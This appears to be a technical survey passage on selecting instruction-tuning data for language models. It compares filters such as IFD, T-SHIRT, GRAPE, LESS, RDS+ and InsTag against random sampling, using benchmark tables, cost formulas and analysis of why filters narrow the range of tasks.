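A winning score above 1 means more wins than losses. For Llama 2 7B trained on 5% of the data, the score was 0.94 with random pairs, 1.13 with pairs chosen by GPT-2 and 1.30 with pairs chosen by Llama 2 7B itself. So GPT-2 selected useful data, but the model being trained selected better data. Selection took 8 minutes with GPT-2 and 161 with Llama 2. Compared directly with the AlpaGasus method, which uses ChatGPT's accuracy scores, GPT-2's selection had a winning score of 1.03 at 5% of the data and 1.17 at both 10% and 15%.

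Three scorers between GPT-2 and Llama 2 in size got 1.17, 1.10 and 1.06, from smallest to largest, when selecting 5% of the data. At 10%, the smallest did worst, with 1.05 against 1.20 and 1.17. Differences of about 0.1 may therefore be noise, and the gap between GPT-2 and random selection is only about twice that. The gain also shrank when the original responses were better. On the version of Alpaca with GPT-4's responses, human raters preferred the model trained on 5% of the data for 49 prompts and the full-data model for 46. The two models were about equal, but training on 5% still saves computing time.

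IFD was based on the idea that difficulty depends on the model. The low overlap at the top of the rankings and the better results from self-scoring support this. But examples selected using GPT-2's scores also beat randomly selected ones, so part of what IFD measures must be a property of the text and not of any particular model.

### Pairs with almost no informative tokens

The pairs that the filter ranks highest are just below the cut-off of 1, right next to the ones it discards. For example, a question about tides might be paired with a generic paragraph about healthy eating. The question doesn't help predict the paragraph's content, but it does show that the text is in English and that an answer should follow, which might lower the loss from 2.00 to 1.98. The resulting ratio of 0.99 puts the mismatched pair at the top of the ranking.

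Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025), in *T-SHIRT*, trace the problem to individual tokens. Let $\Delta_t$ be the change that the prompt makes to the log-probability of token $t$:

$$\Delta_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}), \qquad \text{IFD}_{\text{PPL}} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t\Big).$$

If every $\Delta_t$ is 0.01, the pair scores 0.99 although the prompt affects none of its tokens much. Tokens that depend little on the prompt are common. Once a response has mentioned a famous scientist and the name "Albert", a model gives a high probability to "Einstein" as the next word, whatever the prompt was. With GPT-2 as the scorer, about 22% of the response tokens in the GPT-4 version of Alpaca had a $\Delta_t$ within 0.01 of zero. With Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen 2.5 7B, the share was about 28%.

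T-SHIRT therefore ranks all response tokens in the dataset by $|\Delta_t|$ and averages only over those in the top $k$ per cent. Suppose a response has four tokens with $\Delta_t$ of 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0. Ordinary IFD averages all four and gives $e^{-0.25} = 0.78$. Selective IFD averages only the first two and gives $e^{-0.5} = 0.61$, so the tokens with $\Delta_t = 0$ no longer move the score towards 1.

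How much of the problem this fixes depends on $k$, which Fu and colleagues set to 50 and 75. At 75, the filter removes only slightly more than the 22% of tokens below 0.01. If every token in a response shifted by 0.02, all of them would probably pass the filter and the response would score 0.98, so the stricter setting of 50 fits the argument better.

The other repair deals with unstable scores. One prompt in the dataset asks for the average of four integers. When Fu and colleagues changed "average" to "mean", both the ordinary and the selective score dropped sharply, even though the task was the same. T-SHIRT checks for this by comparing each pair with its neighbours, which here are slightly altered copies of the same pair and not other pairs in the dataset, as they were in DS2. To select $b$ pairs, it does the following:

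1. Add small random noise to the vectors that represent a pair's tokens, and compute the selective IFD of the result. Repeat this 30 times for each pair.
2. Keep the $2b$ pairs with the highest average score over their noisy copies.
3. From these, keep the $b$ pairs whose scores vary least.

Fu and colleagues used GPT-2 to choose 5% of the GPT-4 version of Alpaca, trained two models on that subset and ran eight tests. One of the tests, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems and has an outsized effect on the averages. The columns without GSM8K are recalculated from the published scores.

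| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B, all tests | Llama without GSM8K | Qwen 2.5 7B, all tests | Qwen without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 52,000 pairs | 42.2 | 43.6 | 52.5 | 49.0 |
| Random 5% | 43.0 | 44.7 | 49.7 | 52.1 |
| Longest responses | 46.8 | 46.2 | 56.9 | 52.9 |
| Deita | 45.6 | 45.5 | 56.0 | 52.2 |
| DS2 | 45.5 | 46.7 | 55.9 | 52.2 |
| IFD | 46.9 | 46.3 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| T-SHIRT, $k = 75$ | 47.7 | 46.8 | 57.5 | 53.3 |

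T-SHIRT has the best average in every column. It beats the full dataset by more than 5 points for both models, but ordinary IFD by less than one point. For Qwen, almost all of IFD's 7-point lead over random selection comes from GSM8K, where the model trained on IFD's selection scored 86.5 and the one trained on random data scored 33.1. On the other seven tests, the lead averages half a point. Choosing the longest responses did about as well as IFD.

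Fu and colleagues also tried each repair separately on the six tests with fixed answers. For Llama, ordinary IFD averaged 60.0, selective IFD 60.7, the neighbour check alone 60.8, and both together 60.9. For Qwen, the averages were 70.5, 70.8, 70.8 and 70.9, in the same order. Each repair seems to help a little, and combining them adds hardly any more. When they reversed the neighbour check, keeping the pairs whose scores varied most, the average fell by 2.3 to 4.9 points, which is better evidence that unstable scores are a bad sign.

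T-SHIRT selected 10,000 pairs for Qwen from Magpie, a cleaner set of 300,000 pairs, and beat both IFD and selecting the longest responses on seven of the eight tests. Its lead over IFD on the fixed-answer tests was 0.25 points. T-SHIRT took about 40 minutes to score the 52,000 Alpaca pairs on one graphics processor, compared with 12 minutes for IFD.

### GRAPE and the response that fits

All these filters take each prompt together with the one response that came with it. But developers often reuse prompts across datasets, so the same question may have several good answers by different writers. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, use this to choose the answer instead of the question. Their method, GRAPE, collects a set $R(x)$ of responses to each prompt and keeps the one to which the base model $\pi_0$ gives the highest length-normalised probability:

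$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_{y \in R(x)} \frac{1}{T_y} \sum_{t=1}^{T_y} \log \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \arg\min_{y \in R(x)} L(y \mid x).$$

Here $T_y$ is the number of tokens in $y$. Without division by $T_y$, short responses would nearly always rank higher, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text.

Zhang and colleagues reason that pretraining on a huge amount of text gives the base model a broad and robust distribution, which a comparatively small instruction set can distort. Training on responses close to what the model would already write should change its style and format with less forgetting. They borrow the idea from RLHF, where training on the policy's own responses tends to work better than training on older responses or ones from other sources.

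The NeurIPS 2025 version of the GRAPE paper reports gains of up to 13.8 points over training on responses from the strongest available model, and up to 17.3 points over training on three times as much data. A preprint from earlier that year gives the breakdown, and its tables yield the same maximum gains. The experiment used UltraInteract, a set of about 80,800 prompts in coding, mathematics and logic. Zhang and colleagues sampled more responses from six models of different sizes and removed those with wrong answers. They then used GRAPE to select as many responses per prompt as the original dataset had.

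Both headline gains come from Qwen 2.5 7B, which averaged 56.7 with GRAPE's selection, 42.9 with responses from Llama 3.1 405B and 39.4 with the tripled dataset. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 41.5, 38.8 and 31.7. At least for these small models, training on the stronger model's responses worked less well than training on GRAPE's selection. But the comparison doesn't include a random selection of the same size from the same pool, so it can't separate the benefit of fit from the benefit of mixing responses from several models.

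A second experiment does include that baseline. The researchers took prompts that occur more than once in the training data of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, another open model from the Allen Institute. They kept only the preferred responses from the preference data. This left 350,400 prompts with about 1.03 million responses. The averages below cover mathematics, coding, reasoning, general knowledge and AlpacaEval 2.

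| Response kept for each prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one from the original instruction data | 30.5 | 24.9 | 43.4 |
| Least probable | 30.8 | 25.5 | 42.6 |
| Random | 32.8 | 28.1 | 46.1 |
| Most probable (GRAPE) | 35.9 | 31.9 | 48.6 |
| All 1.03 million responses | 34.2 | 29.9 | 44.8 |

(The preprint labels the least-probable row "Highest", presumably for highest perplexity, since the text describes a baseline with the lowest probability.)

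The prompts are the same in every row, so the differences must come from the responses. GRAPE beat random selection by 2.5 to 3.8 points and selection of the least probable responses by 5 to 6 points. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* reports that GRAPE also beat a model trained on 4.5 times as much data by up to 6.1 points, and that it beat the instruction-tuned Tülu 3 by 3.5 points with a third of the data and half the epochs.

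Fit may not explain all of this. The original instruction responses did worse than a random draw, which suggests that the preferred responses in the pool were better on average, and GRAPE could gain by picking more of them. To test a pool from a single model, Zhang and colleagues sampled ten responses per prompt from Qwen 2.5 72B and let GRAPE choose among them for Mistral 7B. GRAPE's selections gave a length-controlled win rate of 28.1 on AlpacaEval 2, against 25.8 for an existing dataset of responses also generated by the Qwen model. The raw win rate rose much more, from 24.3 to 33.1, but longer answers probably account for much of that rise, so the length-controlled gain of 2.3 points is the safer figure.

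Training on the responses that fit a model best can also make it worse. A model's own responses should be the likeliest of all, and Zhang and colleagues tested something close to them. They fine-tuned a base model, had it write solutions, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on those solutions. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.4 with these solutions and 36.8 with the original UltraInteract data, and the two other models they tried also got worse. They attribute the drop to a loss of diversity. GRAPE therefore seems to need outside responses that contain something to learn and that have already been checked for quality, since a model with old training data could well assign a higher probability to "Jacob Zuma" than to the correct answer to the question about South Africa's president.

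### Where difficulty and fit conflict

GRAPE minimises $L(y \mid x)$, the numerator of IFD, whereas IFD selection favours pairs in which $L(y \mid x)$ is high relative to $L(y)$. The two methods don't directly contradict each other because IFD is normally used to choose among pairs with different prompts, while GRAPE is used to choose among responses to the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction between their method and earlier ones that use perplexity to select instructions.

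Consider two prompts with two responses each, all with the same loss when the prompt is absent:

| Pair | Loss with the prompt | Loss without it | IFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, first response | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| Prompt A, second response | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.95 |
| Prompt B, first response | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.85 |
| Prompt B, second response | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.90 |

GRAPE keeps the first response to each prompt. If a developer instead pools all four pairs and keeps the two with the highest IFD, they get the second response to each prompt. A developer can still use the methods in sequence, first using GRAPE to choose a response to each prompt, then using IFD to choose between the prompts. IFD would rank prompt B higher, because its best-fitting response is still fairly hard. None of the experiments described above tests this combination.

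Even in sequence, a conflict remains. A high IFD can mean that a prompt asks for something the model has yet to learn, or that the available response is a poor match for what the model would write. With one response per prompt, as in Alpaca, the score can't separate the two. GRAPE's results suggest that the second kind of difficulty does harm, so some of the pairs that IFD ranks highest may be ones to avoid. (IFD has also failed as a filter for preference data.)

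The evidence agrees that choosing responses simply because a model gives them low probability doesn't capture whatever is useful about difficulty. When *Superfiltering* selected 5% of Alpaca by GPT-2's perplexity on the response, without dividing by the perplexity of the response alone, the winning score was 0.26, compared with 0.94 for random pairs. GRAPE's least probable responses also did worse than random ones.

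Whether to favour high or low values of a measure may also depend on the task. *InstructDiff* (2026) selects data by changes in entropy, the spread of a model's probabilities over possible next tokens. It reports that reasoning tasks benefit from data that raises entropy, while general instruction-following benefits from data that lowers it. With 10% of the data, this rule improved on full-data training by a relative 17% in mathematical reasoning and 52% in general instruction-following. The older results don't fit this pattern well, since GRAPE's likely responses helped most on reasoning data and IFD's hard pairs came from general instruction sets. But entropy and loss are different quantities, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

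## Filtered data compared with random samples

Papers on data filters often compare a model trained on the filtered pairs with a model trained on the whole pool. The two models have seen different data, but they have also trained for different lengths of time. The number of training steps is

$$\text{steps} = \frac{\text{epochs} \times \text{pairs}}{\text{batch size}},$$

so with three epochs and batches of 128, a million pairs take about 23,400 steps and 10,000 pairs take 234. A shorter run changes the model less, and that alone can raise or lower a score, whichever pairs the filter kept.

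Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, used these settings to train Qwen2 7B on OpenHermes 2.5, a pool of about a million pairs, and on subsets of 10,000 pairs chosen by six selection methods. The model trained on the whole pool scored 80.1 on the mathematics test GSM8K. Four of the six methods scored higher, so any of those four could have been reported as beating the full dataset with 1% of the data. But five random samples of 10,000 pairs scored between 81.7 and 83.5, and none of the six methods reached their average of 82.6.

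A random sample of equal size is a better baseline because it keeps the number of pairs, and so the number of steps, the same, but it doesn't control for response length. A filter that favours long responses gives the model more tokens to learn from, so *OnceSelect* (2026), which selects data for models that handle images, adds a baseline that picks the longest examples. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) instead fixes how many times training may process an example and lets the selection method determine how many different examples to use. A single random sample can also score well by chance. With Llama 3 8B, the five samples from OpenHermes gave average scores from 51.6 to 54.0, so a lead of one point over one random run is weak evidence that a filter works.

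Some recent papers still leave random samples out of their main comparisons. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (Han and Huang, 2026) compares five filters, including IFD and Deita, with training on the full dataset. With 10% of the data, every filter got a winning score above 1, meaning it beat full-data training, on both datasets and with both models. Because all five filters won, part of the gain may come from using less data rather than from how the data was chosen.

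### Selecting for a target task: LESS and RDS+

Judge scores and IFD scores don't depend on what the model will be used for. Targeted selection instead uses a few examples of the intended task to find training pairs that should help with it.

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, do this with gradients. One step of plain gradient descent on a pair $z$ moves the model's parameters $\theta$ by $-\eta \nabla \ell(z; \theta)$, where $\ell$ is the loss and $\eta$ the learning rate. To a first approximation, the loss on a target example $z'$ then changes by

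$$\Delta \ell(z') \approx -\eta \, \big\langle \nabla \ell(z'; \theta), \nabla \ell(z; \theta) \big\rangle.$$

The target loss falls if the two gradients point in similar directions. LESS turns this into a selection rule:

1. Train the model for four epochs on a random 5% of the pool, and save a copy after each epoch. To save memory, train only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA).
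2. For each saved copy, compute the gradient of every pair in the pool, adjusted the way Adam, the usual optimiser, would adjust it. Compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers.
3. Compute and compress the gradients of the target examples, and average them within each subtask.
4. Score each pair by the cosine similarity between its gradient and a subtask's, summed over the saved copies and weighted by the learning rate. Give the pair its highest score on any subtask, and keep the top 5%.

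Cosine similarity ignores the size of the gradients. Long responses tend to have smaller average gradients, so the dot product would favour short responses.

LESS selected training data from 270,000 pairs for three models and three tests: MMLU, the reasoning test BBH, and TyDi QA, which asks questions in nine languages. It beat random selection for every combination of model and test, by 0.6 to 3.7 points. For a target question in Bengali, simpler methods picked Bengali texts from unrelated tasks, while LESS picked an English example that also required finding an answer in a passage.

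The BBH results show that comparing a selection method only with the full dataset can make it look better or worse than it is. Mistral 7B scored 53.0 with all the data, 54.5 with a random 5% and 56.0 with LESS, so half of the apparent gain came from using less data. Llama 2 7B scored 43.2, 38.9 and 41.5 respectively, so LESS scored below the full dataset but beat random selection by 2.6 points. *ProDS* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) refines LESS with gradients from preference pairs and reports 50.8 on MMLU, against 50.2 for LESS and 51.6 for the full dataset. Its table omits the most useful comparison, the random baseline, which scored 46.5 in the LESS study.

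Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one graphics processor. RDS+, from Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, needs no gradients and no warm-up training:

1. Run every pair in the pool and every target example through the base model, and take the vector that its last layer produces for each token (the hidden state).
2. Average these vectors, giving token $i$ of $L$ the weight $w_i = i / (1 + 2 + \dots + L)$. Later tokens count more because the model has read more of the text by then. With four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.
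3. Compute the cosine similarity between each pair and each target example.
4. Go through the target examples in turn. For each, take the most similar pair that is still available, and repeat until the set is large enough.

When data is selected for several tasks at once, the last step also alternates between tasks. When Ivison and colleagues instead averaged the similarity scores across tasks, the result fell from 50.9 to 47.9. Similarities were generally higher for GSM8K than for AlpacaEval, so averaging probably filled the set with mathematics data.

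An older version of RDS did worse than random selection in the LESS study. It used only the last token's vector, but that seems to explain little of the poor result, since switching RDS+ to the last token lowered its score by just one point. RDS+'s round-robin selection may matter more.

### Pools of up to 5.8 million pairs

Researchers had tested most filters by choosing about 10,000 pairs from 100,000 or 200,000. Ivison and colleagues instead used the datasets behind Tülu 2, the predecessor of Tülu 3, without the downsampling its developers had applied. After removing exact duplicates, they had 5.8 million pairs, 94% of them from the Open Orca and FLAN collections.

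They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and tested it on MMLU, GSM8K, BBH, TyDi QA, AlpacaEval, HumanEval (coding) and SQuAD (reading). For the first two columns of scores below, they selected data and trained a model separately for each test. For the third, they trained one model on a single selection for all seven tests. Balanced random selection draws equally from each source, as far as the source's size allows. The last column, calculated from the paper's formulas, shows the compute needed to select 10,000 pairs from 200,000 as a multiple of the compute needed to train on them.

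| Method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million | Selection cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 | 0 |
| Random, balanced | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 | 0 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 | 7 |
| Middling perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 | 7 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 | 10 |
| NV-Embed similarity | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 | 7 |
| GTR similarity | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 | low (small model) |
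| LESS | 44.2 | not run | not run | 30 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 7 |

The methods that ignore the target task, IFD and both perplexity rules, did worse than random selection in every column. NV-Embed and GTR are models that turn text into vectors. Selecting by similarity to the target examples worked better with GTR than with NV-Embed once the pool was large. With 326,000 pairs, only GTR and RDS+ beat balanced random selection. RDS+ also beat the human-curated Tülu 2 mixture, which scored 49.5.

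IFD lost 2.9 points when the pool grew and selection by highest perplexity lost 3.8, even though a larger pool has more good pairs to choose from. NV-Embed lost 1.1, but so did balanced random selection, so that drop may be noise. GTR and RDS+ each gained more than 4 points. One likely reason for the losses is that the top 10,000 pairs are 5% of the small pool but only 0.17% of the large one, and a filter that selects only the most extreme scores will pick up more pairs that were scored wrongly. Choosing pairs of middling perplexity, which avoids the extremes, lost only half a point.

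The cost of selection depends on the size of the pool, because most of these methods have to read all of it. With a pool of $P$ pairs and a selection of $D$, the formulas for RDS+ give

$$\frac{\text{cost of selection}}{\text{cost of training}} = \frac{P}{3D}.$$

Selecting 10,000 pairs from 5.8 million therefore takes about 190 times as much computation as training on them. For 326,000 pairs, the ratio is 6, and for 2.5 million, the largest selection in the study, it is 0.8. RDS+ scored higher than balanced random selection at every size, but when the computation for selection is included, it was worth using only for about 326,000 pairs or more. For smaller selections, a developer would do better to use the same computing power to train on more random data. The formula may overstate the computation needed for selection, since it seems to count reading the pool twice. In practice, processing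 a similar pool of 4.8 million pairs took 87 hours of graphics processor time, while training on 2.5 million pairs took about 500 hours. LESS would have needed gradients for all 5.8 million pairs at three checkpoints, which was beyond the researchers' budget.

With 326,000 pairs, RDS+ came within 0.1 points of training on the whole pool, and with more than a million it did better. Ivison and colleagues also selected 939,000 pairs from the Tülu 3 datasets to train Llama 3.1 8B. RDS+ (76.1) beat the official Tülu 3 mixture (73.3), but so did both kinds of random sample (74.6 and 74.7).

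RDS+ had an advantage over the filters because its target examples came from the same distributions as the tests. To see how much this mattered, Ivison and colleagues replaced those examples with prompts from Arena-Hard. On the Tülu 2 pool, the average score barely changed, at 50.4. On the Tülu 3 pool, the average fell to 67.3, 7 points below random selection, even though the AlpacaEval score rose to 84.5. They emphasize the Tülu 2 result and say little about the Tülu 3 one.

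### Other comparisons with random selection

The study of OpenHermes also used WildChat, a pool of about 440,000 English conversations between users and ChatGPT. Across both pools and two models, no method consistently beat random selection. Xia, Yu and colleagues support this with significance tests, none of which gave a p-value below 0.3. Those tests are weak evidence, because they mix scores from benchmarks with very different averages, and that variation hides a difference of a point or two. The spread of the random samples is more informative. On OpenHermes, IFD scored below the worst of the five random samples with both models.

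*Chasing Random* (2024) reached a similar conclusion with smaller pools, finding that strategies that worked in one setup could fall behind random sampling when the dataset, budget or benchmark changed. Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, included the compute used for selection and found that many powerful methods almost never made the best use of a computing budget. The model being trained had to be about 5 times as large as the model selecting the data for perplexity-based selection to make the best use of the budget, and about 10 times as large for gradient-based selection.

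Results from 2026 are mixed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) rated 62,562 reasoning examples by the structure of their reasoning and kept the top quarter. Its researchers had predicted that this quarter would beat a random quarter by more than 2 points. The top quarter gave a score of 69.5, compared with 69.0 for the random quarter and 69.5 for the full set. Their earlier results had suggested that smaller sets were better, but those sets came from different versions of the data.

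Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested five measures of difficulty on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Random selection was competitive throughout and often the best. By contrast, *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) selected 10,000 pairs from each of three pools and reports beating baselines that included random selection and IFD. It scored 2% to 3% higher than the best baseline with Llama 3 8B and 1% to 2% higher with Qwen 2.5 7B. These leads are about the size of the differences between random samples in the OpenHermes study.

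Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) retested LESS and RDS+ in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, using selections of 500 to 10,000 pairs. Targeted selection usually beat random selection at small sizes, but random selection often matched it as the sets grew. LESS performed best on three of five tasks and RDS+ on one. With a different pool, RDS+ matched or beat LESS.

Nayak and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how far the best-matched set can outperform a random one. The term that depends on the number of pairs, $B$, is proportional to $B^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the vectors. LESS uses 8,192 dimensions, so going from 500 to 10,000 pairs lowers this term by less than 0.04%. The theorem can explain why random samples caught up so soon only if the data actually varies along far fewer dimensions, which they consider possible.

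### Why filters lose to random samples

The best-supported explanation is that filters narrow the range of tasks. A model trained on the 326,000 pairs selected by IFD scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval, well above the 43.2 for balanced random selection, but it scored 17.0 on SQuAD, where random selection scored 87.9. A large share of IFD's pairs came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, which suits a chat benchmark. Some of the drop on SQuAD may come from wordy answers, since SQuAD compares answers with short reference texts. A developer who tested only on AlpacaEval would have judged IFD a success. The loss of coding pairs in AlpaGasus is a smaller case of the same problem.

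Pandia and colleagues measure this narrowing. They sort the pairs into clusters of similar text and compare each cluster's share of the pool, $P$, with its share of the selection, $Q$, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q).$$

Suppose half of the pool is mathematics and half is writing. A selection containing only writing has a divergence of 0.22 from the pool, while a large random sample stays close to zero. In the experiments, random selection always had the lowest divergence, and lower divergence went with higher accuracy, with rank correlations between $-0.71$ and $-0.90$. These correlations seem to combine selections of 1% to 75% of the data. A larger selection resembles the pool more and usually trains a better model anyway, so the correlations probably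 exaggerate the effect of coverage.

Experiments that restore diversity are more convincing. Xia, Yu and colleagues divided OpenHermes into clusters and took the highest-scoring pairs from each one. For Llama 3 8B, this raised the average from 48.7 to 51.1 with IFD and from 47.6 to 52.5 with a filter that prefers high loss. This closed most of the gap with random selection, which averaged 53.0, but neither filter beat it.

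Random sampling preserves the pool's mix of tasks, which helps only if that mix is good. In the Tülu 2 pool, where two collections dominate, balanced sampling beat plain random sampling by 3 points with 326,000 pairs. Pandia and colleagues tried a similar method on 50,000 pairs from Tülu 3, taking one pair from each of many clusters. With 5% of the data, this gave 62.6 on MMLU, against 61.2 for random selection. The two tied on BBH, and random selection won on HumanEval, 36.5 to 31.8. With 25% of the data, the cluster method led on all three tests.

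A second explanation is that modern pools contain less bad data for a filter to remove. Deita's results fit this, since its quality score gained about twice as much over random selection on the weaker pool as on the stronger one. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* also reports its largest gains on noisier pools, although it measures those gains against the full data rather than random samples. But filters had no clear advantage on OpenHermes or on WildChat, which is noisier. The Tülu pools are a mixed case, since they are unfiltered but consist of datasets that the developers had already thought worth using.

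Results on Alpaca may not carry over to larger pools. In *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), random subsets of Alpaca always did worse than the full set, while the paper's own selections did better, so filtering does seem to work on that dataset. Pool size can't be the only difference, though, because IFD was already behind random selection with 200,000 pairs. Alpaca also comes from a single source, and papers that use it rely heavily on chat benchmarks, so a filter that narrows the range of tasks hurts the results less.

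### Where selection still helps

Selection has worked best when the developer knows the target task and has examples of it. LESS depends heavily on those examples. When Xia, Yu and colleagues gave it 1,000 random pairs from OpenHermes as its target, it scored below the worst random sample with both models. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025), another targeted method, reports a lower test loss than random selection with about 8,000 pairs, but the gain was small when the pool and the target came from the same dataset, where a random sample already resembles the target.

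When there is no target task, filtering is most promising for a noisy pool from a single source, such as Alpaca. For a mixed pool, length may be a useful criterion if the selection also covers every cluster. Llama 3 8B scored 56.2 when trained on pairs chosen from OpenHermes by length within clusters, and 55.5 with pairs chosen the same way from WildChat, which was higher than with any random sample. The same method did not improve Qwen2 7B, the stronger model.

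The computation needed for selection matters less when a developer can reuse the results. With LESS, a developer can store the compressed gradients and use them to select data for a new task in under a minute. Small models can also be used to select data. When Ivison and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 1.5B to choose data for eight models with up to 70 billion parameters, the average score was 61.9, compared with 62.5 when they used Llama 3.1 70B.

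## Why instruction-tuning filters judge responses

Filters seem to do worse than random sampling mainly because they narrow the range of tasks. The prompt determines the task in each prompt-response pair, yet most of these filters score the response. The usual argument for scoring responses is based on how instruction tuning works.

### The argument from imitation

The argument has four steps:

1. The loss counts only the tokens of the response.
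2. The model therefore learns to imitate whatever response the data gives.
3. A bad response is then a wrong target, whereas a dull prompt with a good response at worst wastes some training.
4. So a filter prevents the most harm by judging responses.

Instruction tuning conventionally leaves prompt tokens out of the loss, but it does not have to. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023), which describes an Arabic-centred model, follows Alpaca in masking the prompt so that short responses are not penalised.

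The formula for the loss shows how literal the imitation is. Let $\rho(x)$ be the share of training pairs that have the prompt $x$, and $q(y \mid x)$ the share of those pairs that have the response $y$. The average loss per pair is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\Big[H\big(q(\cdot \mid x)\big) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The entropy $H$ measures how varied the responses to a prompt are, and training can't change it. The divergence is zero when the model gives each response the same probability it has in the data. If 3 in 10 answers to the question about South Africa's president name Jacob Zuma, the model with the lowest loss names him 30% of the time.

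The prompt shares $\rho$ only determine how much each prompt counts. If a model could match the responses to every prompt exactly, doubling the number of geography questions wouldn't change its answers to the prompts in the data, but changing the responses would. In practice the shares matter too, because real models match their data only roughly and must also answer prompts that aren't in it.

The size of the training updates also supports the third step. Suppose a response is a single token and the model gives it probability $p$. The gradient of the loss with respect to that token's raw score, before the model converts scores to probabilities, is $p - 1$. If the model already answers "Paris" with probability 0.98, the gradient has size 0.02. If the data instead gives "Lyon" as the answer, and the model gives that a probability of 0.01, the size is 0.99, so the wrong answer changes the model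 about 50 times as strongly by this measure. A correct answer that the model didn't expect has the same large effect, which is how the model learns from the data.

The experimental evidence that bad responses do harm is less direct. In the GRAPE experiments, Zhang and colleagues got clearly lower scores when they trained on the least probable responses to each prompt than when they trained on the most probable ones. But the responses came from published instruction data and preferred responses, so most of the least probable ones were likely not wrong. The small test with deliberately biased answers suggests that a few bad responses in a large set may matter little.

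### A swap test for scores

Changing the prompt and the response one at a time shows whether a score depends on the prompt, the response, or both. If the score changes only when the prompt does, it measures the prompt.

A score that uses both the prompt and the response usually changes when either one changes. Suppose the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is, and the response is "Cyril Ramaphosa". A judge's score should fall if the response becomes "Jacob Zuma". It should also fall if the prompt asks about the president of Kenya instead, but only because the response no longer answers the question. The judge may score questions about Kenya just as highly when the response is correct.

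Another useful swap is to change the prompt and give the new one an equally good response. An accuracy score should stay about the same, as ChatGPT's did for the correct answers about London and "Bonne chance". If the score changes, it is also ranking the prompts.

InsTag and LASER are also worth testing. InsTag uses only prompts, and LASER multiplies a prompt score by a response score.

### InsTag: counting what a prompt asks for

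Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *#InsTag*, measure a prompt by how many things the user asks for. ChatGPT reads each user message in a conversation, without the reply, and labels its intentions with tags such as "information retrieval" or "for loop". ChatGPT produced more than 100,000 tags. The researchers dropped those that occurred fewer than 20 times, then merged spelling variants and near-synonyms, which left 6,587. They also merged tags that nearly always occurred together. GPT-4 found no wrong tags in 96% of the 2,000 tagged messages it checked.

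The tags give two measures. The complexity of a prompt is its number of tags, and the diversity of a dataset is the share of all tags that occur in it. To select data, InsTag does the following:

1. Sort the pool by number of tags, highest first.
2. Go down the list and take an example only if it has a tag that no other example taken in this pass has.
3. At the end of the list, forget which tags are covered and start another pass through the remaining examples. Stop when the set is large enough.

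Suppose three prompts have the tags {code, JSON, error handling}, {code, JSON} and {translation}. InsTag selects the first prompt, skips the second because both its tags are already covered, and selects the third. It selects the skipped prompt on the next pass.

Lu and colleagues used this rule to choose 6,000 examples from a pool of 306,044. The selected examples had 16.6 tags on average, compared with 4.5 in the pool. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on the selected examples scored 6.44 on MT-Bench. Vicuna, a model of the same size trained on about 125,000 examples, scored 6.39. The scores are close, and the two models differ in more than the selection rule.

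Lu and colleagues drew ten sets of 6,000 examples, averaging from 6.7 to 16.6 tags per example, and all ten led to better MT-Bench scores than a random set of the same size. However, the ten sets each covered all the tags, while random sets covered about 72%, so they differed in coverage as well as complexity. Tags were also counted per conversation, so the selection rule may have favoured long conversations, which have more messages to tag, and given the model more response text to learn from.

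To test diversity separately, they held the average at 5 tags and varied the coverage. Scores rose with coverage overall but were roughly flat between 50% and 90%. A random set did about as well as a chosen set with similar coverage. This suggests the tags capture something useful about variety, though all the evidence comes from one benchmark with 80 questions.

### LASER: difficulty times quality

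LASER, from Mirza, Weber and Küch (2025), in *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy*, keeps the judgement of the prompt apart from that of the response. It works like this:

1. A small classifier sorts prompts into seven types of task: mathematics, coding, generation, reasoning, brainstorming, factual questions and extraction.
2. A model predicts the difficulty $f$ of the prompt, meaning how likely an average language model is to fail on it. To train this model, Mirza and colleagues had 18 language models answer questions from a set of 20,000, most of them from existing benchmarks.
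3. A scorer suited to the type of task rates the quality $q$ of the response.
4. The method multiplies the two, $p = f \cdot q$, after putting them on common scales.
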